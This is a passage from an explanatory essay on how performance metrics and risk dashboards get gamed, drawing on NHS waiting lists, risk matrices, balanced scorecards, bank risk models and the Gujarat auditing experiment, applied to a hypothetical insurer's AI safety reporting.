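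New York State had a similar experience when, in 1989, it began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. By 1992 it had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state, but hardly any hospitals used the data to improve except those the reports had identified as poor performers. Researchers also found that the reports gave surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

Bevan and Hamblin conclude that if a measurement system gives nobody a reason to cheat, people probably don't take it seriously, so the designers of an effective system should build in protection against gaming from the start. Bevan and Hood also look for ways to make targets harder to game instead of calling for their abolition. The insurer's dashboard is like Hibbard's private report if only the safety team reads it. If the executive committee reads it too, the safety manager's reputation is at stake, which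 makes both real improvement and gaming more likely.

### Paying hospitals to check their waiting lists

The NHS still relies heavily on deadlines. Its main target for planned care is that 92% of waits should be shorter than 18 weeks, which it last met about a decade ago. The government has promised to meet it again by March 2029, with an interim target of 65% for March 2026.

The figure covers only cases still on the list, so adding or removing cases can change it. If 620 of the 1,000 cases on a list have waited less than 18 weeks, the figure is 62%. If hospitals then treat 50 of the patients who have waited longest, it rises to 620 out of 950, or 65.3%. It rises by the same amount if a clerk instead deletes 50 long waits that are duplicates. If 100 new patients join the original list and nobody leaves, it rises to 720 out of 1,100, or 65.5%, because the new patients have only just started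 waiting.

Checking the list for cases that shouldn't be there is called validation. Some patients have paid for private treatment, moved abroad or recovered, and others are on the list twice. Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* calls this a legitimate process but argues that ministers should be open about it if it accounts for much of the fall in the list. (The trust is an independent health think tank.)

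In 2025 the NHS began to pay providers for validation by results, at £33 for each "clock stop" (the recorded end of a patient's wait) above an agreed baseline. The details come from parliamentary questions that the opposition's health spokesman annexed to his complaint to the statistics regulator (Andrew, 2026). Payments for validation came to £32.535 million in the financial year 2025–26, which would cover about 986,000 extra clock stops if all of it was paid at £33 each. The government estimated that the first validation drive, from April to June 2025, led to around 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier. But it had not estimated value for money, and it held no central figures on how many cases validation had removed.

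### The stock-and-flow equation

Outsiders can still estimate how many cases leave the list without explanation, because the number of cases on a list can change only through arrivals and departures:

unreported removals = list at start + new referrals − completed waits − list at end.

Using published data, Watson and Fisher (2025) found in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* that hospitals completed 86 waits for every 100 new referrals in May 2025. The list should have grown, but it fell by 29,814 that month. Over the two years to March 2025, an average of 244,578 cases a month left the list without a reported completed wait.

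Watson and Fisher don't treat all of these as deletions of people who still needed care. A hospital may have treated a patient but recorded the treatment too late for the monthly return. A patient who misses a first appointment can also drop out of the figures without counting as a completed wait. They conclude that the public data can't show how much each cause contributed.

NHS England, which runs the service, offers a defence in *Derived unreported removals*. Such removals are not new, having averaged 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. Where hospitals gave a reason in 2025, 49% of the unreported removals were patients who had started treatment, compared with 50% among reported completions. At least 73% involved some hospital activity, such as an outpatient appointment, compared with at least 87% of reported completions.

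This makes it unlikely that most unreported removals are patients whom hospitals simply struck off. The evidence is weaker for the rest, because the reasons come from only 113,000 records, a few per cent of the year's unreported removals. The comparison also shows that "completed" often doesn't mean treated. Only half of the reported completions were patients starting treatment, and 29% were decisions not to treat. Hansard's *Waiting Lists* (2026) records the minister Karin Smyth telling Parliament that over 85% of removals were "made as a result of patient care", which is accurate only if care includes decisions not to treat.

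### The March 2026 deadline

The NHS reached its interim target in March 2026, when 65.3% of waits were under 18 weeks (Healthcare Management, *NHS hits interim 18-week waiting target*). According to Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026), 70% of the improvement since April 2025 came in the last two months before the deadline, helped by £120 million of short-term funding. The trade journal HSJ found 21 trusts where performance had been getting worse until February and the whole year's improvement came in March.

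Part of the late surge came from extra evening and weekend clinics, which treated patients. But HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* quoted experts who attributed most of March's improvement to a record number of unreported removals. NHS England's defence doesn't settle this, because its data on the reasons for removals are from 2025.

The change is less striking over longer periods. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* counted 4.6 million unreported removals in the government's first 18 months, compared with 4.3 million in the 18 months before. Critics had also blamed validation when the list fell by 87,000 in November 2025, but *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, by the waiting-list software firm Gooroo, found that unreported removals weren't particularly high that month. The suspicion is therefore much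 better supported for March 2026 than for the whole period.

The Health Foundation, another think tank, reported that the NHS had missed four other targets for planned and cancer care that were due at the same time. For instance, 1.3% of waits had lasted more than a year, against a limit of 1%. More than four in ten hospital trusts missed the standard set for each trust. This looks like effort diversion, but the evidence is weak because two of the four targets were only narrowly missed and the share of cancer patients treated on time rose slightly over the year.

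In March 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England’s Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026) concluded that the waiting-time statistics met its code of practice, but asked for more information about unreported removals. NHS England then added these removals to its published figures. Andrew's complaint followed in June. The regulator agreed with much of it, replying that the statistics "do not yet clearly distinguish" treated patients from those removed without treatment. They also don't show how many of the removed patients later rejoined the list. The regulator made no finding that anyone had manipulated the figures.

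Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) reports that progress stalled and the list grew in the month after the deadline. By September 2026 the list had reached 7.38 million cases, slightly more than in May 2025, according to *NHS backlog data analysis* (2026) by the BMA, the doctors' union. The same figures imply that about 66% of cases had waited less than 18 weeks, so the NHS has kept the percentage it reached in March even though the list is longer. Kirby's *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* (2026) reports a Health Foundation projection that, on recent trends, it will take 35 weeks rather than 18 to treat 92% of patients in 2029. The foundation cites rising referrals from family doctors.

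### A 30-day deadline for AI findings

Suppose the insurer requires engineers to close 90% of serious findings within 30 days. Testers record 20 in a quarter, and the engineers fix 15 of them (75%) in time. The other five are hard to fix. The table shows how the team could raise its percentage before the deadline without fixing any of the five.

| What the team does | Calculation | Closed within 30 days |
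|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 ÷ 20 | 75% |
| Reclassifies four of the hard findings as minor | 15 ÷ 16 | 94% |
| Splits ten of the easy findings into four tickets each | 45 ÷ 50 | 90% |
| Closes three of the hard findings as "risk accepted" | 18 ÷ 20 | 90% |

Reclassifying is probably the hardest of these to challenge, because severity depends on judgement. Some English ambulance trusts put five times as many calls in category A as others, but inspectors struggled to prove that anyone had reclassified calls to meet the target. A manager may have a good reason to change a finding's rating on day 28, but a change that late is more suspect than one made on day 2.

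Closing a finding without repairing it can also be legitimate. Some findings are duplicates or concern systems the company has since retired, just as some people on a waiting list no longer need an operation. A senior manager may also have the authority to accept a risk. But the dashboard is misleading if it counts these closures together with repairs, as the NHS's "completed" waits include decisions not to treat. If the insurer also paid a bonus for each closure above a baseline, it would be using the same incentive as the £33 scheme.

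The stock-and-flow equation also works for findings. Suppose a quarter begins with 12 serious findings open. If 20 are added and 15 are repaired, 17 should be open at the end. If the team has also reclassified four and accepted the risk on three, the dashboard will show 10, and executives can ask what happened to the other seven. The equation won't reveal recorded repairs that don't work, or splitting, which adds equally to the new findings and the repairs.

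Starting the 30-day clock late would also improve the figure, much as leaving patients in ambulances did for hospitals. Once a finding has passed day 30, the deadline gives engineers no reason to fix it in week six instead of week twenty. They would improve the figure more by working on a minor problem that is still within the deadline. The NHS partly addresses this with a separate limit on waits of more than a year, and the insurer could similarly limit how many findings stay open beyond 90 days.

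Retesting an old fix is the insurer's equivalent of a follow-up eye appointment. If the claims agent's vendor replaces the underlying model, the filter that stopped the invoice attack might no longer work. Retesting has no deadline, so a team short of time will be tempted to postpone it, and the dashboard will show only that the team is closing new findings faster.

The insurer may still benefit from a deadline. The A&E research found that a crude time limit saved lives even though it distorted decisions, in a setting where delay itself did harm. An exploitable flaw in the claims agent also becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open. But Gruber and his colleagues could check whether the A&E deadline reduced deaths, whereas a ticket's closing date shows only when someone closed it. To learn whether the 30-day rule has made customers safer, the insurer would have to retry the original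 attacks, along with some reworded versions, after engineers close the tickets.

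## Combining indicators into a score or a colour

Even if all four of the insurer's lines were accurate, the executive committee would still have to turn them into one judgement about whether the company's AI is safe enough. Companies often do part of this work in advance by combining the lines into a weighted score, placing each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, or giving each line a red, amber or green status. All three methods discard information, and the people who supply the numbers soon learn what is discarded.

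### Weighted scores

To calculate a weighted score, an analyst puts every line on the same scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

score = (weight 1 × line 1) + (weight 2 × line 2) + …, where the weights add up to 1.

If the weights are equal, the score is the average.

Suppose the insurer scores each line out of 100. It deducts 5 points for each percentage point of attack success, so the current 2% scores 90, as do the other three lines. Then the vendor replaces the model behind the claims agent, attack success jumps to 14%, and that line drops to 30. The next quarter, staff complete some overdue assessment forms, close small findings sooner and confirm fewer incidents, which adds 5 points to each of the three easy lines, while attack success worsens to 17%.

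| | Systems assessed | Closing time | Incidents | Attack success | Average | Worst line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 75 | 30 |
| Second quarter | 95 | 95 | 95 | 15 | 75 | 15 |

The average stays at 75, although 85 of the 500 test prompts now succeed instead of 70.

The weights in a combined score determine how much a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, a point gained on paperwork cancels a point lost on security, though the executives probably never decided that the two were worth the same. A team that wants a better score will look for the points that take the fewest hours to gain, which are usually the ones for paperwork. In this example, the score would have fallen only if attack success had carried more than 25% of the weight. If it had carried 10%, with 30% for each of the others, the score would have risen from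 84 to 87.

The choice of scale matters as much as the weights, but executives are less likely to ask about it. An analyst could reasonably score attack success as the percentage of attack prompts that failed. That score would be 86 in the first quarter and 83 in the second, and the equally weighted average would rise from 89 to 92 even though the claims agent became easier to trick.

The same thing happens when a company averages across sites or systems. The trade magazine Quality Digest describes a hospital board that watched one overall incident rate built from many separate measures. The rate looked unremarkable until someone split it into those measures.

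### Reporting only the worst line

A company could instead report whichever line is lowest. The insurer's summary would then fall from 30 to 15, and completing more forms could not hide the drop. This suits risks where a good result in one area doesn't offset a bad result in another. For example, even if every document sorter passes its assessment, a fraudster may still be able to trick the claims agent.

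Reporting only the lowest score discards even more information than averaging does. A company with scores of 90, 90, 90 and 30 gets the same result as one with 30 on every line, so its staff could let the three good scores fall to 30 without changing the summary. The rule also ignores importance, so a score of 25 for late paperwork would hide a score of 30 for fraud.

Noise also lowers a summary that reports the worst line. If four lines all have a true value of 80 and each measurement is typically off by 5 points, the lowest will read about 75 on average. With 20 such lines, it will read about 71. Adding a new test therefore tends to lower the summary even if the test finds nothing unusual, which gives managers a reason to keep new tests off the dashboard. Removing the worst line immediately improves the summary, though it would also improve an average.

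A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is a compromise. In the example, it falls from about 68 to 60 because a low score lowers it more than a high score raises it. However, few executives could explain what a geometric mean of 60 means.

### Likelihood-by-impact grids

Risk managers often rate each risk's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, then look up the combination on a coloured grid. The insurer might rate likelihood as low below a 10% chance per quarter and high above 50%, and impact as low for a loss under $10,000 and high for one over $100,000. It colours a cell red if one rating is high and the other is at least medium, green if one is low and the other is at most medium, and amber otherwise.

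| Risk | Chance per quarter | Loss if it happens | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant misquotes a policy and the company must pay refunds | 55% | $12,000 | Red | $6,600 |
| Fraudsters trick the claims agent with hidden instructions | 45% | $90,000 | Amber | $40,500 |
| Claims agent pays a batch of claims twice | 9% | $95,000 | Green | $8,550 |

The red risk has the smallest expected loss of the three, and the amber risk's expected loss is about six times as large. An executive who gives large losses more weight than their expected value would rank the refunds even lower.

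The grid gets the order wrong because it treats every value within a band as equal. A $12,000 loss and a $90,000 loss are both "medium", while likelihoods of 45% and 55% fall into different bands. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that grids can give a higher rating to a smaller risk, and that they do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. In that case, they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This may often apply to AI deployers, if their systems make many small mistakes and few expensive ones. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether grids improve decisions, although national and international standards include them.

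Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains to project managers the conditions Cox worked out for a grid's colours to agree with the underlying numbers. One is that no red cell may share an edge with a green cell, because two almost identical risks could sit on either side of that edge. Meeting this condition isn't enough, since the insurer's grid does so and still colours a larger risk green and a smaller one red.

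Some companies number the likelihood and impact levels from 1 to 5 and multiply them, which looks more precise but isn't. Suppose each impact level stands for ten times the loss of the level below. A risk with likelihood 4 and impact 2 scores 8, and so does one with likelihood 2 and impact 4, although the second loss is 100 times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects hypothetical and real cases of illogical rankings, including a fuel-leak example from Cox. The team behind the paper was developing its own quantitative tool, so it had an interest in showing the grid's failures, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

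A team can change a risk's colour by changing an estimate that nobody can verify. Lowering the estimated chance of refunds from 55% to 49% turns the first risk amber. A team can also change the colour by splitting a risk into smaller ones. If it lists five separate ways to trick the claims agent, each with a 9% chance of a $90,000 loss, the amber risk becomes five green ones, though the total expected loss is still $40,500.

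People who use grids often value the discussion behind a rating more than the rating itself. That is a fair reason to hold the workshop where engineers and claims staff argue about how likely a fraud is, but a weaker reason to show directors the colour, especially if the workshop produced estimates that someone could have multiplied together.

### Red, amber and green status

A status colour shows only where a number falls relative to one or two thresholds. Suppose the insurer's attack-success rate is shown as green up to 2%, amber up to 5% and red above that. In a test of 500 prompts, a rise from 10 successes to 11 changes the colour from green to amber, but a rise from 11 to 25 leaves it amber. The colour can also change by chance. If the true rate stayed at 2%, the test would still produce more than 10 successes in about 40% of quarters.

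The colour does not show how close a dashboard line is to the next threshold or which way it is moving. A team therefore gains most by pushing a line just over a threshold, as with the eight-minute ambulance target.

Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, studied a distributor of heating and plumbing products that based bonuses on colour ratings. Every month, it rated each branch in one division green, amber or red on 17 measures. Each green earned every employee in the branch 3 points, each amber 1.5 and each red nothing. For branch staff, a point was worth £1 in 2003, so they could earn at most £51 a month, or about 5% of salary. Another division kept its old bonus based on branch profits, and the researchers compared each branch in the first division with the nearest one in the second.

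Over the two years of the scheme, sales rose by an average of £4,538 a month more in the branches with the colours. Costs rose by at least as much, so trading profits didn't improve. One branch manager described looking at the colours and working on the measures that were easy to influence: "The ones I couldn't do, I just had to leave." A safety team whose dashboard shows attack success in red and overdue forms in amber might well work on the forms and leave the attacks.

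The study can't isolate the effect of the colours, because the company also introduced new measures, sent managers more detailed reports and removed their discretion over bonuses. The scheme had some value. Branches that earned more non-financial points also made higher profits, although good managers may have done well at both. Branches with more experienced managers responded better, which Griffith and Neely attribute to those managers' ability to work out what was behind 17 separate figures.

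Companies often combine the colours again into an overall status, like the "risk posture" in O'Connor's board template. On the distributor's scale, the insurer's three green lines and one red line would score 9 of 12 points, or 75%, both before and after the red line fell from 30 to 15.

### Which lines evaluators notice

A summary can hide a lot, so a company could instead show executives every indicator and let them judge. Accounting researchers have studied how people make such judgments with the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992. It supplements financial results with measures of customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. Each division is supposed to have some measures that suit its own strategy.

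In *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), Lipe and Salterio tested whether evaluators use those special measures. They gave 58 MBA students the scorecards of two divisions of a clothing company. Each scorecard had 16 measures with targets. Eight, such as sales growth, were common to both divisions, and eight, such as errors in filling catalogue orders, were unique to one. The researchers separately varied whether the common and unique measures were strong or weak. The students then rated each division's manager out of 100. According to Taylor (2004), strong common measures raised the ratings, but strong unique measures had no similar effect. Researchers call this common-measures bias.

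The usual explanation is mental effort. Evaluators can compare two divisions on sales growth at a glance, but have to work out for themselves whether an error rate in catalogue orders is good. Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy found the same pattern outside business in a 1974 experiment. People comparing two students to predict their grades relied more on scores available for both, even when the experimenters paid them for accuracy or gave them feedback.

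The effect may depend on how much the numbers differ. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, note that every measure in the original experiment was above target, by about 6.5% in the weak condition and 10.6% in the strong one. They repeated the experiment with results 20% above or below target and with 40 business students, two of whom gave unusable answers. The table shows the average ratings.

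| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Common measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

In the study by Gagne and colleagues, the unique measures changed the average rating by 13.5 points, a statistically clear effect (p = 0.004), and the common ones changed it by 8.7, which was borderline (p = 0.056). The researchers can't tell whether the size of the gaps or the missed targets made the difference. Their students had also practised building a scorecard beforehand. So people don't always ignore unique measures, but may overlook them when the differences are small.

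Other researchers have looked for remedies:

- Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in *The balanced scorecard*, found that evaluators used unique measures more if they had to justify their ratings to a superior, or if an independent party had vouched for the scorecard.
- Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in *The Balanced Scorecard*, found that evaluators relied more on measures linked to a division's strategy than on common ones, but only when the researchers explained the strategy. Humphreys and Trotman's *The Balanced Scorecard* (2011) found that the bias persisted if only some of the measures had such a link.
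- In an experiment by Roberts and colleagues (2004), evaluators rated each of the 16 measures separately, a formula combined the ratings, and the evaluators could then adjust the total. This reduced the bias.

Telling people to use all the measures seems to have less effect. In *Mitigating Common Measures Bias*, Weiler (2020) gave some participants a three-minute training session on the value of every measure. Afterwards they reported giving more weight to non-financial measures, but only the weight they gave to financial ones explained how their ratings changed. A second experiment with a hands-on exercise had much the same result. The insurer's executives may therefore sincerely promise to consider every line and still decide based on the familiar ones.

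### How a bank weighted its scorecard

Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer (2003) studied how managers weighted performance measures in practice at a large US retail bank, which they call Global Financial Services. Albertsen and Lueg (2014) describe the bank's scheme for branch managers in *The balanced scorecard's missing link to compensation*. The scorecard had six categories: financial results (three measures), strategy (7 to 18), customers (two), control (three audit judgements), people (five qualitative assessments) and standards (another five). Supervisors had no formula for weighting these when they rated each branch manager below, at or above par, and the ratings determined a quarterly bonus.

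According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, supervisors ignored some measures on the scorecard, brought in factors that weren't on it, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They gave more weight to financial measures than to non-financial ones, and more to measures with targets than to those without. They didn't favour the non-financial measures that best predicted financial results, though a supervisor trying to improve the business presumably would have.

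Branch managers complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard. This is one bank, and detailed accounts like it are rare. Of the 117 empirical studies of balanced scorecards that Albertsen and Lueg found in well-regarded journals, only six explained in detail how an organisation linked its scorecard to pay.

The evidence on executives' own pay is similar. Weiler cites an analysis of companies on *Fortune*'s "most admired" list, all of which used financial criteria to set the chief executive's pay, while only 42% used customer criteria and 13.5% used business processes. Adding a measure of good conduct may do little to correct this. Newswise's *Evaluators of employees tend to favor financial performance* reports an experiment in which participants assessed bank managers on both profit and social responsibility. Participants tended to penalise managers who fell short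 in the area the participants cared about more, but were not especially generous to those who did well in it. The researchers doubted that such a scorecard gave managers a real incentive to be responsible.

If the insurer's executives weigh the four lines in their heads, they may be using an unwritten formula that changes from quarter to quarter, and the safety team will try to guess it. Closing time will probably get more weight than it deserves as a sign of safety, because it has a target and looks like an ordinary business figure.

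### Which tests get funded

Common-measures bias could also affect which tests a company pays for. Suppose the insurer's safety team can afford one new test this year. The first option checks whether a system leaks personal data, and the team can run it on all 50 systems. The second tests only the claims agent, by sending it forged claims with doctored photographs. The team expects the first to prevent $50,000 in losses ($1,000 per system) and the second to prevent $200,000.

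The data-leak test looks better on a dashboard. It gives every department a score, so executives can rank the departments and ask the lowest-scoring one why it is behind. The forged-claims test produces a single figure with nothing to compare it with, much like catalogue errors at the clothing company. A dashboard that counts the share of systems tested would show 100% for the data-leak test and 2% for the forged-claims test.

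It is an inference that companies fund the test that fits every system ahead of the one that only the riskiest agent needs. The experiments asked people, mostly students, to rate managers rather than divide a testing budget, and none involved AI. But according to Gagne and colleagues, Lipe and Salterio argued that people who disregard unique measures when they judge past results are also likely to disregard them when they make decisions.

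The more encouraging results from Gagne and colleagues don't help much here. They suggest that executives would notice if the claims agent failed the forged-claims test badly, but nobody will see that failure until the company has paid for the test.

It can make sense to start with the common test, because it costs little per system and may find an unexpected problem in a document sorter. Executives can still guard against the bias by looking at expected losses as well as coverage. Experiments by Banker and colleagues suggest that it helps to explain why a special measure matters, so the head of risk could add a note to the forged-claims proposal stating how much money the agent can pay out without a person's approval. Having to defend the testing budget to the board might also help, as having to justify ratings did in the study by Libby and colleagues.

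### The case for summaries

Four lines for each of 50 systems would make 200 figures, more than the executive committee has time to read. Its members will ignore most of them whether or not the company provides a summary. If it doesn't, each executive will summarise the figures privately, as the bank's supervisors did, and nobody will be able to check the weights.

Publishing the formula lets people challenge it. An engineer who thinks attack success deserves 60% of the weight instead of 25% can say so at a meeting. A weighted score also tells managers how to trade one objective off against another, which the economist Michael Jensen criticised the balanced scorecard for failing to do. The formula gives every indicator some weight, which may be why combining separate ratings mechanically reduced the bias in the experiment by Roberts and colleagues.

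Meyer, one of the researchers who studied the bank, argues in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002) that people sacrifice whatever a single measure leaves out, but that many measures are hard to combine into an overall judgement. A single number may also encourage surrogation.

In Meyer's most successful example, the entrepreneur Ed Moldt ran more than 200 small businesses, with total revenues of over $1 billion a year, by tracking three to five non-financial measures for each. He checked these every day and didn't need to merge them into a score. But the business Meyer describes in detail leases sewage treatment plants, with stable technology and predictable customers, so its owner could learn most of what mattered from a handful of measures. A claims agent is harder to track with so few measures because its vendor can replace the underlying model.

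The purpose of the summary also matters. Gibbons and Kaplan describe executives using the balanced scorecard, which Kaplan co-invented, by applying their own judgement to the measures instead of managing by formula. Relying on judgement seems safer for deciding what to investigate than for setting bonuses, where discretion led to the complaints at the bank.

Quality Digest argues that a summary can safely leave out detail if lower-level managers keep watching the measures behind it. At the insurer, someone would have to notice that attack success had risen from 14% to 17% and be able to report it to the executive committee while the score was still 75.

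## Deciding who measures and who reports

An engineer who works on the claims agent would probably be the first to notice that the attack success rate had risen from 14% to 17%, but may also have promised the sales department a launch in March. Whoever produces a figure for the dashboard knows something about the system and has something to gain or lose from the result. The insurer could assign the measurement to any of four groups.

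| Who measures | What they know | Their interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| The product team that builds the claims agent | The most, including which fixes they rushed and which inputs nobody has tried | A bad figure delays their launch |
| A central safety team | How attacks work across all the company's systems, but they need the product team to explain the details | A worrying figure may win them staff, while a good one makes their past work look successful |
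| Internal audit | The company's records and procedures, but often little about language models | They have no stake in the launch, but the same company employs them |
| An outside auditor | How other companies handle the problem, plus whatever the insurer shows them | Their reputation depends on accuracy, and their next contract may depend on a satisfied client |

A team can be independent for one dashboard metric but not for another. The insurer's safety team is somewhat independent of the product when it attacks the claims agent, but it is assessing its own performance when it reports how quickly it closes findings.

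### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks offer some of the best evidence on self-measurement, because researchers can later compare a bank's estimates with whether its borrowers defaulted. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under older international rules, a €1 million loan to a company typically required €80,000 of capital. Later rules let banks with approved models base the amount on their own estimate of how likely the borrower was to default. If a bank's model cut the requirement to €40,000, the bank could make twice as many such loans with the same capital.

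Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied the change to model-based regulation using records of individual loans in Germany. Banks systematically understated their risk, and those with more to gain understated it more. In an earlier version of the paper, actual default rates exceeded predicted rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so a bank that expected 2% of its borrowers to default would have seen 2.5% to 3% default. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often than others, although banks held less capital against them.

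Any model can be wrong, so the gap alone doesn't prove banks manipulated their estimates. But honest errors shouldn't grow with the benefit to the bank. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated safer, which suggests they knew about the extra risk when they set the rates.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, found something similar in banks' trading. Banks report a value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 100. If losses exceed it much more often than that, the bank has understated its risk. The paper found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk more often in the following quarter. The problem was worse when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most need accurate reports.

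Applying this to AI is an inference, but the insurer could easily create the same incentive. Suppose it lets the claims team choose the agent's payment limit, as long as expected losses stay within the earlier tolerance of $10,000 a quarter. Reducing the reported attack success rate from 2% to 0.5% would let the team raise the limit from $500 to $2,000. If the claims team also runs the attack test, every prompt it leaves out as "unrealistic" may let its agent pay larger claims. If the reported rate were 0.5% but the true rate were 2%, the company would expect to lose $40,000 a quarter at the higher limit.

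### How JPMorgan halved a risk figure

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The office's value-at-risk exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank's $125 million limit. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit of $140 million after staff told him an improved model was coming. According to the US Senate report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the new model cut the office's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million. This change put the bank back under its limit, although the traders had not halved their positions.

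The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found that the model's developer worked with the trading side of the office and had never built a value-at-risk model before. Staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the developer had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 20% instead of 40%. This made the market look less volatile than it was, though the investigators couldn't tell how much of the fall in value-at-risk it explained.

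JPMorgan did have a separate group to review such models. Its reviewers noticed that the manual process was prone to error but approved the model anyway. In May the bank returned to the old model and raised its published first-quarter average for the office from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost more than $6 billion.

Some staff sincerely believed that the old model exaggerated the risk, and a better model can legitimately produce a lower number. But executives should have been concerned that an office over its limit was replacing the model that measured its risk. If the insurer's claims team proposes a new judge for the attack test just after the line turns red, executives could ask for several months of results from both judges before retiring the old one.

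### Reports that improve on the way up

An accurate measurement can still change before executives see it. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers for *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007). The managers biased their status reports about 60% of the time, and were twice as likely to make a project look better as worse. Using a model of how these biases combine with managers' honest mistakes, the researchers estimated that only 10–15% of the biased reports were accurate. In those cases, a manager had judged the project too favourably and then reported it too pessimistically.

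The survey covers only the step from project manager to executive, but a figure at the insurer passes through more hands. If three people in turn each softened 40% of bad reports, independently of the others, the share that arrived untouched would be

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22%.

In practice, managers don't act independently. One who expects a boss to soften a report may leave it unchanged, or may soften it first to avoid an argument. The arithmetic still shows why a modest tendency to soften reports at each level could make a large difference at the top.

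In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), Keil and three colleagues warn that an aggressive audit team can't make up for staff who withhold information, and that people tell less to auditors they don't trust. They add that putting a powerful executive in charge of a project can increase misreporting, and that executives often ignore the bad news they receive. Some executives may prefer not to know, like the Soviet officials who benefited from their subordinates' false reports.

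An easy partial remedy is to print two or three sentences from the testers beside the figure and let nobody else edit them. The testers could soften their own wording, but nobody could soften it further.

### Accurate figures about the wrong danger

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel's January 2007 report distinguished personal safety, which means preventing injuries such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP's managers had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel found serious process-safety weaknesses at all five refineries.

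The injury rates could have been accurate. A refinery can have few sprained ankles while its pressure equipment deteriorates, and major explosions are so rare that years without one are weak evidence that the refinery is safe. A more independent team counting the same injuries would have reported the same reassuring figure.

BP also audited process safety, but the panel was concerned that it relied heavily on its own staff to do so, and that the audits concentrated on whether the refineries complied with requirements and had the right management systems in place. BP sometimes failed to correct the problems that audits found. An internal auditor at the insurer could similarly confirm that 48 of 50 systems have a completed assessment without checking whether the assessment of the claims agent considered forged photographs. To prevent this, the board would have to let auditors question the choice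 of indicators as well as the numbers.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Outsiders have conflicts of interest too. The most direct test of how to reduce them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court made environmental audits compulsory in 1996 for plants with a high potential for pollution. Each plant had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the state regulator.

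Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and lenient auditors found it easier to get hired, despite safeguards that looked strong on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Plants in the study reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably inventing at least part of their readings.

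Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
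- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges didn't compete for these plants' business.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

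The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, to check how honestly those auditors reported. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, like the ambulance times just under eight minutes.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false pass, which implies a false-pass rate of about 6%, and they reported readings 50% to 70% higher. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to it, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

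A separate survey about six months after the last audit visit found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including orders to cut off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk.

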